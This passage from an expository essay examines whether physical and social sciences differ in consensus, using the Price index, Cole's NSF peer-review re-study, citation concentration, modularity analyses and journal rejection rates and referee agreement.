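| Engineering | 39.0% | 33.6% | 6.3% | 1.9% |
| Mathematics | 28.9% | 24.4% | 4.9% | 0.7% |

These estimates are rough because some of the growth comes from the database adding journals, no field grew at a perfectly steady rate, and the model doesn't fit the newest papers well, so differences of half a point probably mean nothing.

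Even after the correction for growth, physics, chemistry and the biosciences have higher ageing rates than either group of social sciences, and biology splits as Fanelli and Glänzel predicted. So Price's idea has some support that growth does not explain.

Other rows fit less well. Engineering is level with cell biology on the raw index in 2014, but only because its literature quadrupled in 22 years. Once we adjust for growth, engineering papers age more slowly than social science papers. The same adjustment moves the economic and political social sciences, which are near the bottom of the raw index in 2014, ahead of the biology of whole organisms.

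The mathematics literature grew at almost exactly the same rate as that of chemistry, about 2.9-fold, so growth cannot explain why its index is eleven points lower. Mathematicians do cite older work, but few people would say this is because they have failed to settle their questions. A correct proof from 1960 is still correct, and someone who needs the theorem has every reason to cite it. Similarly, a botanist or zoologist may need the original description of a species, however old it is. Zhang and Glänzel cite a 1999 study by Glänzel and Schoepflin, who found that literature ages slowly in theoretical and fundamental research and in subjects with a historical component, such as botany, zoology and entomology, and faster in the life sciences and the less fundamental parts of physics and chemistry. The same contrast appears within physics in the 2014 figures, where applied physics has an index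 of 38% and mathematical and theoretical physics has 28%.

A low Price index can mean either that a field's old questions are still open or that its old findings still hold. Moed's 1989 work led Wouters to a similar conclusion, that Price oversimplified by using the index to divide hard science from soft. The index also performed poorly when Fanelli and Glänzel tested it across twelve disciplines.

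At the other extreme, a journal can have a high index without a research front. Zhang and Glänzel list the five journals with the highest values in 2014. Three are a medical journal that reviews recent findings on nutrition, a magazine about computer networks, and *Water Environment Research*. The other two, *The Washington Quarterly* (78%) and *Survival* (70%), publish essays on foreign policy and security. These two score as high as or higher than Price's physics and biochemistry journals because their essays discuss recent events and so cite recent publications.

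## Do physicists agree more than sociologists about new work?

Price assumed that researchers who cite a lot of recent work must agree about it. The sociologist Stephen Cole looked for agreement more directly, by measuring how often scientists reach the same verdict on the same new research or the same colleague. *The Hierarchy of the sciences?* (Cole, 1983) brings together seven years of his studies comparing the natural and social sciences. It concludes that fields differ in how much settled knowledge they have, but hardly at all in how much their researchers agree about new work.

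### The core and the research frontier

Cole's later book *Making Science* defines a field's core as the contributions that have passed evaluation and that everyone accepts as true and important. The research frontier is all the work that researchers are still evaluating, most of which will never enter the core. Two physicists can therefore teach the same course on electromagnetism and still disagree about whether a colleague's next experiment is worth doing.

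Cole looked for the core in undergraduate textbooks. According to the encyclopedia article *Hard and soft science*, he found that textbooks in the soft sciences rely on more recent work, while those in the hard sciences change less over time. Price expected the opposite in research papers, where recent references were supposed to indicate a hard science. The two ideas are compatible because researchers in a settled field can build quickly on recent papers while first-year students learn long-established results.

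Like Price's index, the textbook comparison is sensitive to how fast a field has grown. A sociology textbook with a chapter on divorce also needs current figures because marriage has changed, even if sociologists agree about the causes of divorce. Still, the finding fits what Lodahl and Gordon's respondents said about course content. Few people dispute this half of Cole's conclusion, but the other half, about the research frontier, is surprising.

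### Reviewing the same proposals twice

Cole's best evidence about new work comes from the US government's National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research. The NSF sends each proposal to several specialists, who rate it from "poor" to "excellent". Cole and his colleagues converted these ratings to a scale from 10 to 50.

The study began with about 1,200 proposals that the NSF had considered in 1975 in ten of its programmes. According to figures from the study in Cicchetti (1993), *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions*, the NSF funded 92% of applicants with ratings of 40 or more and turned down 86% of the others. Garfield (1993), in *Refereeing and Peer Review. Part 4*, reports that an applicant's age and track record made little difference. This suggests that the NSF followed its reviewers' opinions, but it doesn't show whether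 other reviewers would have agreed.

To find out, Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and the statistician Gary Simon had new specialists review proposals on which the NSF had already decided, and published the results in 1981 as *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review*. They took 25 funded and 25 unfunded proposals from each of the NSF's programmes in chemical dynamics (how chemical reactions proceed), solid-state physics and economics. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences sent each proposal to about four reviewers, some of whom saw the applicants' names while others received versions with the names removed. It was hard to hide who the applicants were, because removing every clue to their identity made a proposal almost unreadable.

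The researchers then had to separate disagreement between reviewers from differences in quality between proposals. Suppose four reviewers give one proposal 50, 40, 40 and 30, and another four give a second proposal 40, 30, 30 and 20. The spread within each set of four comes from disagreement between reviewers. The gap between the two averages, 40 and 30, may reflect a difference in quality, but it may also be partly luck, because averages of only four ratings would differ somewhat even if the proposals were equally good. With 50 proposals, an analyst can estimate how much the averages would vary through luck alone, subtract that from the observed variation, and treat the rest as real differences between proposals.

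Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, gives the resulting variances for solid-state physics. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) In the NSF's original reviews, the variance was 48.9 between reviewers of the same proposal and 24.3 between proposals. The article prints the second figure as 243, but only 24.3 is consistent with the other results. Real differences between proposals therefore made up 24.3 / (24.3 + 48.9), or about a third, of the variance in individual ratings. The other two thirds came from which reviewers rated each proposal.

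This fraction is called the intraclass correlation. It is 1 if reviewers of the same proposal always agree, and about 0 if they agree no more than reviewers of different proposals do. Cicchetti calculated it for all three programmes, because the original researchers had used only the variance between reviewers as a rough guide to disagreement. The table shows his results. Its last column gives Harnad's figures for the correlation between the old and new reviewers' average ratings.

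| Programme | Agreement, original NSF reviewers | Agreement, new reviewers, names shown | Agreement, new reviewers, names removed | Correlation between old and new averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical dynamics | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Solid-state physics | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Economics | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.66 |

Economics has the highest figures in every column, though by a small margin, whereas it should have the lowest if the traditional hierarchy applied to the frontier. The ordering also holds when the scores are converted to verdicts. Cicchetti divided the proposals at an average rating of 40, above which the NSF usually funded them. The old and new reviewers put 38 of the 50 economics proposals, or 76%, on the same side of this line. By chance they would have agreed on 57%, so they achieved 44% of the possible improvement over chance. The equivalent figure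 for chemical dynamics is 16%.

### How much of a decision is luck?

In about a quarter of cases, the new reviewers' ratings implied a different funding decision from the NSF's. If decisions were pure luck, half would change, and if reviewers always agreed, none would. Cole, Cole and Simon concluded that a proposal's fate depends about half on the proposal and its author and about half on "the luck of the reviewer draw".

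Harnad thought that counting reversals made the results sound more dramatic than they were. The researchers ranked the 50 proposals in each programme by their old and new average ratings, and counted a reversal whenever a proposal was in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. Harnad argued that this count gives no information beyond the correlation between the two sets of ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.62 implies that about 29% of proposals will change halves. Even a correlation of 0.95, which most people would call excellent agreement, implies that 10% will, because there are always many proposals near the middle.

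He also objected that the new reviewers' ratings were not decisions. NSF staff read the reviewers' comments as well as their ratings, and in economics they also consulted a panel, a step the study did not repeat. They chose from all the proposals submitted and funded about 40% in these programmes, whereas half the proposals in the study's sample had been funded. The new reviewers also knew that nothing depended on their answers, and rated proposals about 7% lower on average.

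Harnad also proposed using more reviewers. Averaging reduces the influence of individual opinions, so four reviewers are more reliable than one. With an intraclass correlation of a third, the average ratings of two independent panels of four should correlate at about 0.67, close to what the study found. For two panels of sixteen, the correlation should reach 0.89, and only about 15% of proposals would fall in the top half for one panel and the bottom half for the other.

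In a commentary on Cicchetti's article, Cole agreed that more reviewers would give a more reliable average, but denied that this would solve the problem, because specialists would still disagree. A journal that published whatever most specialists liked might also reject innovative work. He wanted the NSF to admit publicly that many of the proposals it rejects are as good as many that it funds, and to give rejected applicants a sympathetic appeal.

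Cole is right on this point, at least for anyone trying to measure consensus. A large enough panel can produce a stable average even if its members agree on very little, so we should compare fields by the agreement between individual reviewers, which was about a third in physics and slightly more in economics. Harnad's criticisms also mostly concern how large the luck component is, not the comparison between fields. If counting reversals exaggerates disagreement, it does so in both fields.

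Neither side thought the disagreement was careless. Jonathan Cole described it as "well-considered variance in opinions among equally qualified reviewers", who differed about things like the importance of the topic and the quality of the applicant's past work. Harnad went further and argued that some disagreement is essential to science. If so, it might be a bad sign for a field if its reviewers always agreed.

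### Is the frontier really the same everywhere?

The two physical sciences in the study clearly did not have much more consensus than economics. Cole's general claim, that the natural and social sciences have about the same level of consensus at the frontier, goes far beyond this result.

None of the three programmes in the re-review was in sociology. Economics is an unusual social science, and in Van Buskirk and colleagues' survey, economists agreed more about where to publish than academics in any other field. Physicists might therefore agree only as much as economists do and still agree more than sociologists. Fanelli summarises Cole's evidence as showing that physicists and sociologists agree to a similar extent about both colleagues and proposals, but the re-review can't support the comparison with sociology.

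Cole also compared how far scientists agreed when they rated one another. This evidence does cover sociology, but agreement about colleagues may reflect shared knowledge of their reputations. Two sociologists who reject each other's theories may still agree that a third is eminent because they know where she works and which prizes she has won. By the usual definition of hardness, reputation should have less influence in a hard science.

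The NSF samples were also small. With 50 proposals and about four reviews of each, an intraclass correlation of 0.33 has a standard error of about 0.08. If the true correlation in physics were 0.2 higher than in economics, a single comparison of this size would miss the difference about half the time. The correlation was slightly lower in physics than in economics in all three sets of reviews, so a lead that large for physics is unlikely. But the three sets cover the same proposals and are not independent tests, so physics could still have a modest lead.

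The intraclass correlation also depends on how much the proposals differ in quality, as well as on how much the reviewers disagree. If the variance among the solid-state physics proposals had been 12 instead of 24, and the reviewers had disagreed just as much, the correlation would have fallen from 0.33 to 0.20. This could hide the consensus Cole was looking for. Physicists who agree on what makes a good project may not bother to submit bad ones, so their reviewers would have only small differences to judge and the correlation would be low despite the strong consensus. The variance between reviewers avoids this problem, but it depends on whether reviewers in a field use the whole scale or give nearly everyone "very good".

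All the proposals in the study also went to one agency, the NSF. Researchers who expect the NSF to dislike their approach may never apply, so some of the deepest disagreements in a divided field would never reach reviewers. NSF staff choose the specialists who review each proposal. Suppose a field is split between two schools, and each thinks the other's work worthless. If staff send every proposal to reviewers from its author's school, the reviewers will mostly agree about which proposals are good, and the split won't show in their ratings. If staff instead send each proposal to two reviewers from each school, the reviewers will agree far less, even though the field is equally divided in both cases.

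The Coles found no evidence that NSF staff picked reviewers in a biased way, since the new reviewers gave similar ratings. But both groups of reviewers could still have shared a school of thought, because the academy's committee may have looked for the same kinds of specialist. Mitroff and Chubin, in *Peer Review at the NSF*, complained that Cole had presented no data, such as interviews, on how much reviewers' personal preferences affect their judgment of quality. They suggested studying whether reviewers' and applicants' styles of inquiry affect decisions. Without this information, an agreement figure of a third could describe a field where everyone partly agrees or one where researchers review their allies' proposals.

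At least two of these problems would make the fields look more alike than they are. The restricted range of proposals could hide greater agreement among physicists, and sorting reviewers by school of thought could make a divided social science look more united.

Some independent evidence supports Cole. Fanelli notes that when researchers combine many studies of one question, the studies' results vary about as much in the physical sciences as in the social sciences. He also cites historical work showing that controversies are common at the frontier of every field, and that scientists usually establish which experiments were sound only after the controversy ends. In his commentary, Cole pointed to *Physical Review Letters*, a leading physics journal. According to its editors, the two referees for each submission at first agreed only 10–15% of the time.

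Other researchers interpret the evidence differently. Simonton (2012), in *Assessing Scientific Creativity*, cites Cole's 1983 article among his sources for the claim that consensus varies greatly between fields, and ranks it highest in the physical sciences, then the biological, then the social. Simonton had earlier combined some of Cole's measures with others into a single index. Combining measures may reveal a weak tendency that no single measure can detect, if several point the same way.

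### Why sociology has no core

If physicists and sociologists disagree equally about new work, the fields must diverge later, when physicists accept some of their new results and put them in textbooks and sociologists do not. Cole later made this his main complaint about his own discipline, attributing sociology's lack of progress to the absence of a core of universally accepted knowledge. He argued that knowledge accumulates fastest when evidence and logic have the most influence on scientists' decisions. Where politics and ideology have more influence, competing theories can survive indefinitely because no result will persuade their supporters to give them up.

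Not all sociologists accepted this diagnosis. Wallace argued in *Progress in sociology* that the priority was to standardise definitions, as other sciences have done. This is plausible, because if one researcher defines social class by income and another by occupation, they can get opposite results about class without contradicting each other, and their findings cannot form a shared core.

Another sociologist, Randall Collins, attributed the difference to equipment. As Evans and colleagues summarise his view, technology let natural scientists keep discovering new phenomena, and they came to gain more credit for new discoveries than for contesting old ones. On this account, natural scientists reach consensus partly because they find new discoveries more rewarding than old disputes, and a field without such equipment may go on arguing however rational its members are.

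These explanations imply different things about whether sociology could acquire a core. If the problem is definitions, sociologists could agree on them within a few years if they wanted to. Ideology might be harder to remove, because people who study society also have opinions about how it should be run. If Collins is right, sociologists would have to wait for the invention of suitable instruments. Unlike Comte's explanation, none of the three requires societies to be more complex than atoms, although complexity might be why good definitions and instruments are so hard to find.

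### What this means for counting papers

Most scientometric indicators use recently published papers, which are part of the frontier. If Cole is right, an indicator that measures agreement about new findings should give physics and sociology similar scores. Similar scores would not mean that the two sciences are equally hard, because their cores might still be very different.

If Cole is right, an indicator that ranks physics above sociology must reflect something other than agreement about new findings. It might indirectly reflect agreement about the core. Paper length may do this, since a paper can be short because its readers accept the background, even if they reject its conclusion. Reference lists mix core and frontier, because the same paper may cite a standard method and a disputed new result, so a single score computed from the whole list averages over both.

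Some indicators test Cole's claim. Fanelli deliberately sampled papers from the frontier of every discipline and still found a hierarchy in how often they confirmed their hypotheses. Evans and her colleagues found differences between the natural and social sciences in the wording of new abstracts. If these measures reflect consensus, the frontier is less uniform across disciplines than Cole thought, but they may instead reflect bias or writing habits.

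Cole's distinction also suggests measuring how disputes end, not just how many there are at one moment. Evans and colleagues describe work by Shwed and Bearman, who used citation networks to trace consensus forming in particular scientific debates. Shwed and Bearman did not think their method applied to whole disciplines, where some harmless disagreement is always going on. But following a set of such debates for twenty or thirty years in each of several fields would show how often researchers settle a question and how long it takes, which a count of this year's papers cannot show.

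## Do fields that agree cite the same papers?

Cole found that physicists and economists disagree about new proposals to a similar extent. Physicists might still agree more than economists do about which past work matters, and this should affect what they cite. Researchers look for such agreement by measuring citation concentration (how unequally a field's papers share its citations) or by counting the references that two papers have in common.

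### Citation concentration

Researchers often summarise citation concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists also use for income inequality. It is 0 if all papers have the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a single paper has them all. The coefficient equals the sum of the differences in citation count between every pair of papers, divided by the number of papers times the total number of citations.

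Suppose five papers have 0, 1, 2, 5 and 12 citations, or 20 in total. The differences within the ten possible pairs add up to 56, so the Gini coefficient is 56 / (5 × 20) = 0.56. If one paper had all 20 citations, the differences would add up to 80 and the coefficient would be 0.80, the highest possible value for five papers.

Concentration could be a sign of consensus because researchers who agree on which contributions are important should keep citing the same few. But five papers with 0, 0, 2, 8 and 10 citations have the same coefficient as the first set, 0.56. The first set has one leading paper, while this one has two of similar standing, which could be the founding works of rival schools.

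Cole used citation concentration as one measure of consensus and found that citations were not consistently more concentrated in the natural sciences than in the social sciences. This fits his view that the research frontier is much the same across the sciences, but it is weak evidence because measured concentration also depends on which papers and years an analyst counts.

For example, adding five uncited papers to the first set raises its coefficient from 0.56 to 0.78, although nobody has changed what they cite. The coefficient also tends to be higher when papers have few citations on average. If every paper had the same chance of being cited, luck alone would produce a coefficient of about 0.67 at an average of half a citation per paper, but only 0.18 at an average of ten. Papers collect citations slowly, so the same papers will tend to look more unequal after two years than after ten.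 A field whose papers attract few citations can therefore look more united than one whose papers attract many.

### Very large fields

Citations can also become more concentrated as a field grows. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Chu and Evans analysed about 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 and their roughly 1.8 billion citations. When electrical engineers published about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1% of papers received about 9% of citations and the bottom half received 44%. When they published more than 100,000, the top 1% received almost 17% and the bottom half 20%.

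Electrical engineers probably did not come to agree so much more about their subject. Chu and Evans think citations become concentrated because researchers who face too many new papers fall back on well-known ones, and new ideas struggle to attract enough attention to displace them. They also found that the most-cited papers in large fields tend to keep their places from year to year.

However, fields usually grow as they age, which allows another explanation. In their supplement, Chu and Evans describe how researchers in a small, new field might try several approaches until they settle on a fruitful canon, which then helps the field grow. In that case, consensus would lead to both the concentration of citations and the growth. They acknowledge that their analysis cannot rule this out.

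Search engines may concentrate citations too, since listing much-cited papers first brings them more readers. Zhang and Glänzel's results contradict part of the 2008 study of online journals by James Evans, Chu's co-author. Evans also argued in that study that researchers cited fewer different articles as archives went online. If he is right, a field could look more united only because its members use the same software to find papers.

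### Papers with references in common

Bibliographic coupling links two papers that cite the same earlier work, and the link is stronger the more references they share. Ana and Ben, the glacier researchers in the earlier example, shared four of their ten references. How much this overlap tells us depends on how many papers they could have cited. If each had picked ten at random from 40 relevant papers, they would have shared four or more about one time in five. With 400 papers, this would happen about once in 25,000 times.

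The link is also better evidence of common ground if neither author knew of the other's work. If Ana had published two years earlier, Ben could have taken references from her list. Fanelli and Glänzel point out that most coupling studies cannot exclude this because they pool papers from several years. They used papers published almost simultaneously, at the start of 2012, and their coupling results generally supported the hierarchy. Even with simultaneous publication, though, Ana and Ben might both have relied on the same review article.

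Fanelli and Glänzel summarise earlier coupling studies that also found differences between fields. In one, papers in special issues of natural science journals had more references in common than those in social science journals, whose shared references were older. Another found that shared references were more unequally distributed in physics than in psychology. These findings suggest that physicists have more common ground, but each study compared only a few fields.

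As a field grows, its papers can have fewer references in common even as the most cited papers take a larger share of citations. Suppose the two stages of electrical engineering are sets of 10,000 and 100,000 papers, with citations spread equally within the top 1% of papers, within the next 49% and within the bottom half. The chance that two random references are to the same paper then falls from about 1 in 6,000 to about 1 in 26,000. Citations are actually unequal within each group, which would narrow the gap, but the field's growth can easily outweigh the extra inequality.

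Hargens (2000), in *Using the literature*, compared networks of references among papers on particular research topics in several disciplines. Authors in some areas cited recent work disproportionately often, as Price would have expected at a research front, while those in others favoured foundational works. The areas did not fall in a simple order from the physical sciences through the behavioural sciences to the humanities.

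Hargens then read the passages in which authors cited one another. Foundational works received a disproportionate share of the citations that gave examples of a perspective or general approach instead of supporting a specific point. A sociologist might cite a classic of Marxist theory in this way to show which school she belongs to. Others in her school would cite it too, which would raise both concentration and coupling, but this shows only agreement within the school, and members of a rival school may reject the whole approach.

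### Dating the end of a dispute

Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The Temporal Structure of Scientific Consensus Formation*, looked for such divisions by tracking citations over time among papers on one disputed question. They reasoned that supporters of rival answers mostly cite their own side, so their papers form separate clusters. As researchers settle the question, the network should divide less clearly into clusters.

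They measured this with modularity. An algorithm sorts papers into clusters, and modularity is the share of citations that fall inside clusters minus the share that would do so by chance. Suppose a network has 100 citations and two clusters of equal size. If the citations were random, about half would fall inside the clusters. If 90 do, modularity is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, and if 55 do, it is 0.05.

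In 2013, while the US Supreme Court was considering two cases on same-sex marriage, Justice Scalia remarked that sociologists disagreed considerably about whether being raised by a same-sex couple harms children. adams and Light (2015) tested this claim in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*. They searched the Web of Science, a citation database, for papers on parents that also mentioned homosexuality or related terms. About 19,400 papers remained after they removed unconnected papers and the sparse early literature.

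They next divided the literature into overlapping periods and built a citation network for each. They based the length of each period on the median age of cited works, so that each network covered the literature still in use. For every period ending between 1977 and 2013, they sorted the papers into clusters and calculated modularity. Because modularity depends on network size, they scaled it by the logarithm of the number of papers.

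Modularity was high until the mid-1980s, fell sharply until the mid-1990s and then stayed low. Following Shwed and Bearman, adams and Light interpreted the early period as one of rivalry and the lasting low modularity as a sign of consensus.

The search had also picked up many irrelevant papers, such as studies of same-sex twins. The researchers therefore started from the works cited in three legal briefs and a statement in the journal *Pediatrics*, and followed citations one, two and three steps outwards. This gave networks of 523, 1,667 and 2,912 papers. Modularity fell in all three, but it fell later in the networks closer to the original works. The method gave a rough date for the consensus, and that date depended on the choice of papers.

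Modularity doesn't show which answer researchers agreed on, so adams and Light read the most-cited tenth of papers from four periods. Those from the period ending in 1985 reported mixed results, mostly from interviews with small samples. By 1990, researchers were comparing children of lesbian single mothers with those of other single parents, to separate the effects of the mother's sexuality from those of a break-up. In the periods ending in 2000 and 2010, the overwhelming view was that the children did no worse. Mark Regnerus, a prominent critic of this conclusion, accepted that the field largely agreed on it but objected to the quality of the evidence. This is good independent support for the method's result.

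In *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, a reply to critics, Shwed and Bearman (2012) distinguish three paths that scientific disputes can take. Climate research followed a "spiral", moving quickly from one answer to new questions. Research on smoking in the 1950s was "cyclical", because researchers kept returning to old questions. Research on autism and vaccines was "flat", because scientists continued to respond to irrelevant criticism from outside. The Conversation dates the settlement of whether humans are responsible for climate change to the early 1990s, and notes that the tobacco industry prolonged the smoking debate by funding biased research. Published disagreement can therefore reflect industry funding as well as unsettled evidence.

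### Are clusters rival camps?

Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012), in *Detecting communities through network data*, doubted that Shwed and Bearman's clusters were opposing sides. They objected that the method counts every citation as a friendly link, though some are hostile, and found that distinguishing even a small share of hostile citations changes the clusters substantially. In the literature on same-sex parenting, for example, several authors cited Regnerus's 2012 paper only to rebut it. Bruggeman and colleagues argued that without this distinction, the clusters represent specialised subfields, and authors who don't cite each other may not disagree.

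Shwed and Bearman replied that their critics had misunderstood the role of clusters in the procedure. They also argued that classifying citations as friendly or hostile requires expert judgment, which would reintroduce the bias they designed the method to avoid. This is a drawback of classifying citations, but it doesn't show that clusters represent opposing sides of a debate.

Evidence from physics supports the critics on that point. *Community Structure of the Physical Review Citation Network* (2009) reports a modularity of 0.543 for the journals of the American Physical Society. Randomly rewired versions of the network, which kept the number of citations to each paper and the order of publication, had a modularity of only 0.18 to 0.25. The real network is therefore more clustered than chance would produce, but its clusters correspond to topics. For example, three citations joined the cluster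 on charge density waves to the one on the Hubbard model, a simplified description of electrons in solids. An analyst who compared the 0.543 with the modularity of a single sociological debate might wrongly conclude that physicists are deeply divided.

Comparing a literature with itself at an earlier date avoids some of this problem, but modularity can also change for reasons unrelated to a dispute. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* tracks bibliographic coupling in two HIV/AIDS journals and finds that modularity generally rose between 1988 and 2008, interrupted by a sharp fall after the journals began to label articles by discipline in 1999. Researchers had not become less sure that HIV causes AIDS, so the rise more plausibly reflects specialisation.

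Modularity can also fall when researchers create a new field. *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas* (2026) finds this in superstring theory and two areas of network research, using networks that link earlier works when later authors cite them together. The fall suggests that separate groups had begun to draw on a common literature. But physicists still argue about whether superstring theory describes the real world, so researchers can share a literature without having settled their field's main question.

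The same study shows that correcting for network size is difficult. Dividing modularity by the logarithm of the number of papers, as adams and Light did, makes sense if larger networks tend to have higher modularity. In these three areas they tended to have lower modularity, and the researchers could not rule out growth as a partial cause of the decline. The correction also lowers the score by about a third as a literature grows from 500 to 10,000 papers, even if the clustering stays the same.

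Finally, some clusters result from gaps in the data. *Reconnecting Fragmented Citation Networks with Semantic Augmentation* (Vu, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) studied 662,369 papers in mathematics and operations research, the mathematical study of decisions such as scheduling. The algorithm found 33 clusters, two very large ones and 31 with at most 148 papers each. The database covered 67.5% of the references in the small clusters, but only 17.4% were both covered and to work from the study period, 2000 to 2024. Mathematicians often cite old theorems, so limiting a study to recent papers removes many of their links. Adding links between papers with similar titles and abstracts reduced the 33 clusters to two. The small clusters contained too few papers to affect modularity much, but counting each cluster as a school of thought would have added 31 that probably did not exist.

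### Agreement or crowding?

A rise in citation concentration as a field grows is weak evidence of agreement, because Chu and Evans's results suggest that crowding would produce the same rise. Concentration is more informative when the literatures being compared cover the same period and have similar sizes and numbers of citations per paper. Even then, it matters how authors use the most-cited papers. If authors from otherwise separate clusters all rely on the same paper for a specific result, they probably agree about that result, but a paper they cite in a list of famous names at the start of an introduction may only be well known.

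Changes in the list of leading papers would also help separate the two explanations. If researchers settle questions and move on, new papers should regularly replace old ones at the top, whereas in a crowded field the old ones should stay. This test can mislead in fields such as mathematics, where old theorems remain useful. Complete agreement can also remove a work from reference lists. For example, physicists use Newton's laws of motion every day without citing the *Principia*.

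## What do rejection rates and reviewers' agreement show?

Citation patterns are only indirect evidence of whether researchers agree. Journals and conferences produce more direct evidence, because their editors and reviewers judge each submission. Researchers have used both the share of submissions a journal rejects and how often its reviewers agree as indicators of consensus. Rejection rates follow the traditional order of the sciences quite well, but reviewers' agreement does not.

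### Why sociology journals reject more than physics journals

In *Patterns of Evaluation in Science*, Zuckerman and Merton (1971) collected the 1967 rejection rates of 83 journals. The table shows most of the journals' fields.

| Field | Journals | Average rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| History | 3 | 90% |
| Philosophy | 5 | 85% |
| Political science | 2 | 84% |
| Sociology | 14 | 78% |
| Psychology, except experimental and physiological | 7 | 70% |
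| Economics | 4 | 69% |
| Experimental and physiological psychology | 2 | 51% |
| Mathematics and statistics | 5 | 50% |
| Anthropology | 2 | 48% |
| Chemistry | 5 | 31% |
| Biological sciences | 12 | 29% |
| Physics | 12 | 24% |

The pattern also appeared within fields. The *American Anthropologist*, which was mostly about culture and society, rejected 65% of submissions, while the *American Journal of Physical Anthropology* rejected 30%. Among the physics journals, only the *American Journal of Physics* had an unusually high rate, 40%, and it published articles on the teaching and history of physics instead of new research. The pattern was so regular that Zuckerman and Merton questioned a chemical physics journal's reported rejection rate of 75%. The editor replied that 75% was the acceptance rate.

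Zuckerman and Merton interpreted the gap partly as a difference in consensus. Where authors and editors share standards, authors know what counts as adequate work and seldom submit hopeless papers. Editors of high-rejection journals complained of receiving many such papers. One, whose journal rejected nine papers in ten, turned down about 40% immediately as unpublishable in any learned journal. Zuckerman and Merton did not know how common these papers were in each field, though editors' comments suggested that the humanities and social sciences received more.

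They also noticed that editors of low-rejection journals tended to publish doubtful papers, while editors of high-rejection journals tended to reject them. This alone could produce a large gap in rejection rates, even if referees at both kinds of journal agreed equally often. For example, at each of two journals, the two referees might both like 50% of submissions, both dislike 20%, and disagree on the other 30%. If one editor publishes the disputed papers and the other rejects them, the journals' rejection rates will be 20% and 50%.

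Zuckerman and Merton themselves raised the main rival explanation, a shortage of journal space. Physics papers were short, and authors often paid part of the printing costs from their grants. Between 1950 and 1965 *The Physical Review* and its sister journal of short reports grew from 3,920 pages a year to 17,060, while membership of the American Physical Society grew 2.4-fold. Over the same years the American Sociological Association's membership grew 2.5-fold, but its official journal stayed about the same length.

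In 1988 Hargens tested this explanation by following the rejection rates of 30 journals over time. If space were the constraint, a journal that can print 50 papers a year would reject 75% of 200 submissions and 87.5% of 400. But he found that rejection rates were very stable and that changes in submissions hardly affected them. He concluded that space shortages do not explain the differences between disciplines, and that a model of how journals evaluate manuscripts could.

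This is good evidence against the shortage explanation but weaker evidence for consensus, because rates would also stay stable if each journal had a customary level of selectivity and its editors added or cut pages to maintain it. The gap was still there two decades after Zuckerman and Merton's survey. Anderson, in *Getting Science Papers Published*, reported that Hargens's article and an independent study had both found markedly lower rejection rates in the physical sciences than in the social sciences.

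### Agreement beyond chance

Comparing referees' verdicts on the same paper avoids the problem of editors' policies. But referees will sometimes agree by luck, and they will do so more often if they both reject nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 if the referees always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as luck would produce.

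For example, suppose two reviewers read the same 100 papers and each accepts 20. They both accept 8 and both reject 68, so they agree on 76%. If each had chosen 20 papers at random, they would on average have both accepted 4% (20% × 20%) and both rejected 64% (80% × 80%), and so agreed on 68%. Their actual agreement is 8 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 32, so kappa is 0.25. Even with 76% agreement, the second reviewer rejected 12 of the 20 papers that the first accepted. If each reviewer had accepted half the papers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 76% would give a kappa of 0.52.

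Zuckerman and Merton listed early figures in a footnote. Referees for two biomedical journals agreed on 75% of 1,572 papers, against 62% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.34. For one sociology journal, 72.5% of 193 pairs of judgements agreed, against 53.9% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.40. After correcting for chance, the sociologists agreed slightly more than the biomedical referees.

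Physicists seemed to agree far more. In a sample of 172 papers that two referees had judged for *The Physical Review* between 1948 and 1956, the referees gave opposite recommendations on only five. Zuckerman and Merton did not report how much agreement to expect by chance, but kappa would be about 0.7 even if each referee had recommended publishing 95% of the papers. This is some of the best evidence that physicists agree more about new work. But Zuckerman and Merton counted referees as agreeing even if they asked for somewhat different revisions. Their figure is also hard to reconcile with the 10–15% initial agreement that Cole cited for *Physical Review Letters*. The two figures almost certainly measure different things, and *Letters* referees also had to judge whether a result was important enough for a selective journal.

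Cicchetti, who calculated the agreement figures for the NSF proposals, also reviewed studies of journals and found consistently low agreement among referees. He thought that what referees agree about depends on how specialised their field is. In broad areas such as general medicine, social psychology, cultural anthropology and cross-disciplinary physics, they agreed much more about what to reject than about what to accept. He inferred that the reverse was true in specialised areas such as nuclear physics and physical anthropology, because rejection rates there were low and editors followed referees closely. This division doesn't match the traditional hierarchy of the sciences, because it groups some physicists with cultural anthropologists.

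Part of this contrast may be arithmetic. In the example above, the second reviewer confirmed 85% of the first one's rejections but only 40% of the acceptances. By chance the figures would have been 80% and 20%, so both were a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Reviewers at any journal that rejects most papers will seem to agree better about bad papers than good ones.

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010), the largest summary of such studies, combined 70 agreement figures from 48 studies of 19,443 manuscripts. The average kappa was 0.17. Studies that reported intraclass correlations or ordinary correlations gave an average reliability of 0.34, about the same as for the NSF's physics proposals. The true figure is probably lower, because studies of fewer manuscripts reported higher agreement, which suggests small studies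 with low agreement went unpublished. When Bornmann and his co-authors gave large studies more weight, the average fell to 0.23.

They found no effect of discipline, and took this as support for Cole's view that consensus is low at every research frontier. But the comparison used only 44 figures: 23 from the social sciences, 11 from medicine, seven from the natural sciences and three from economics and law. Converting their estimates back to reliabilities gives about 0.33 for the social sciences and 0.32 for the natural sciences. The margin of error for the natural sciences runs from about 0.19 to 0.45, which could easily hide a moderate lead over the social sciences. The natural sciences category also combines physics with biology, so the comparison cannot test a graded hierarchy.

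Physics journals reject far fewer papers than sociology journals, though their referees may agree no more often. Zuckerman and Merton explain the difference in rejection rates mainly by which papers authors submit. Rejection rates may therefore reflect agreement about minimum standards, which is closer to a field's core, while referees' agreement may reflect consensus at its research frontier.

### The NeurIPS experiments

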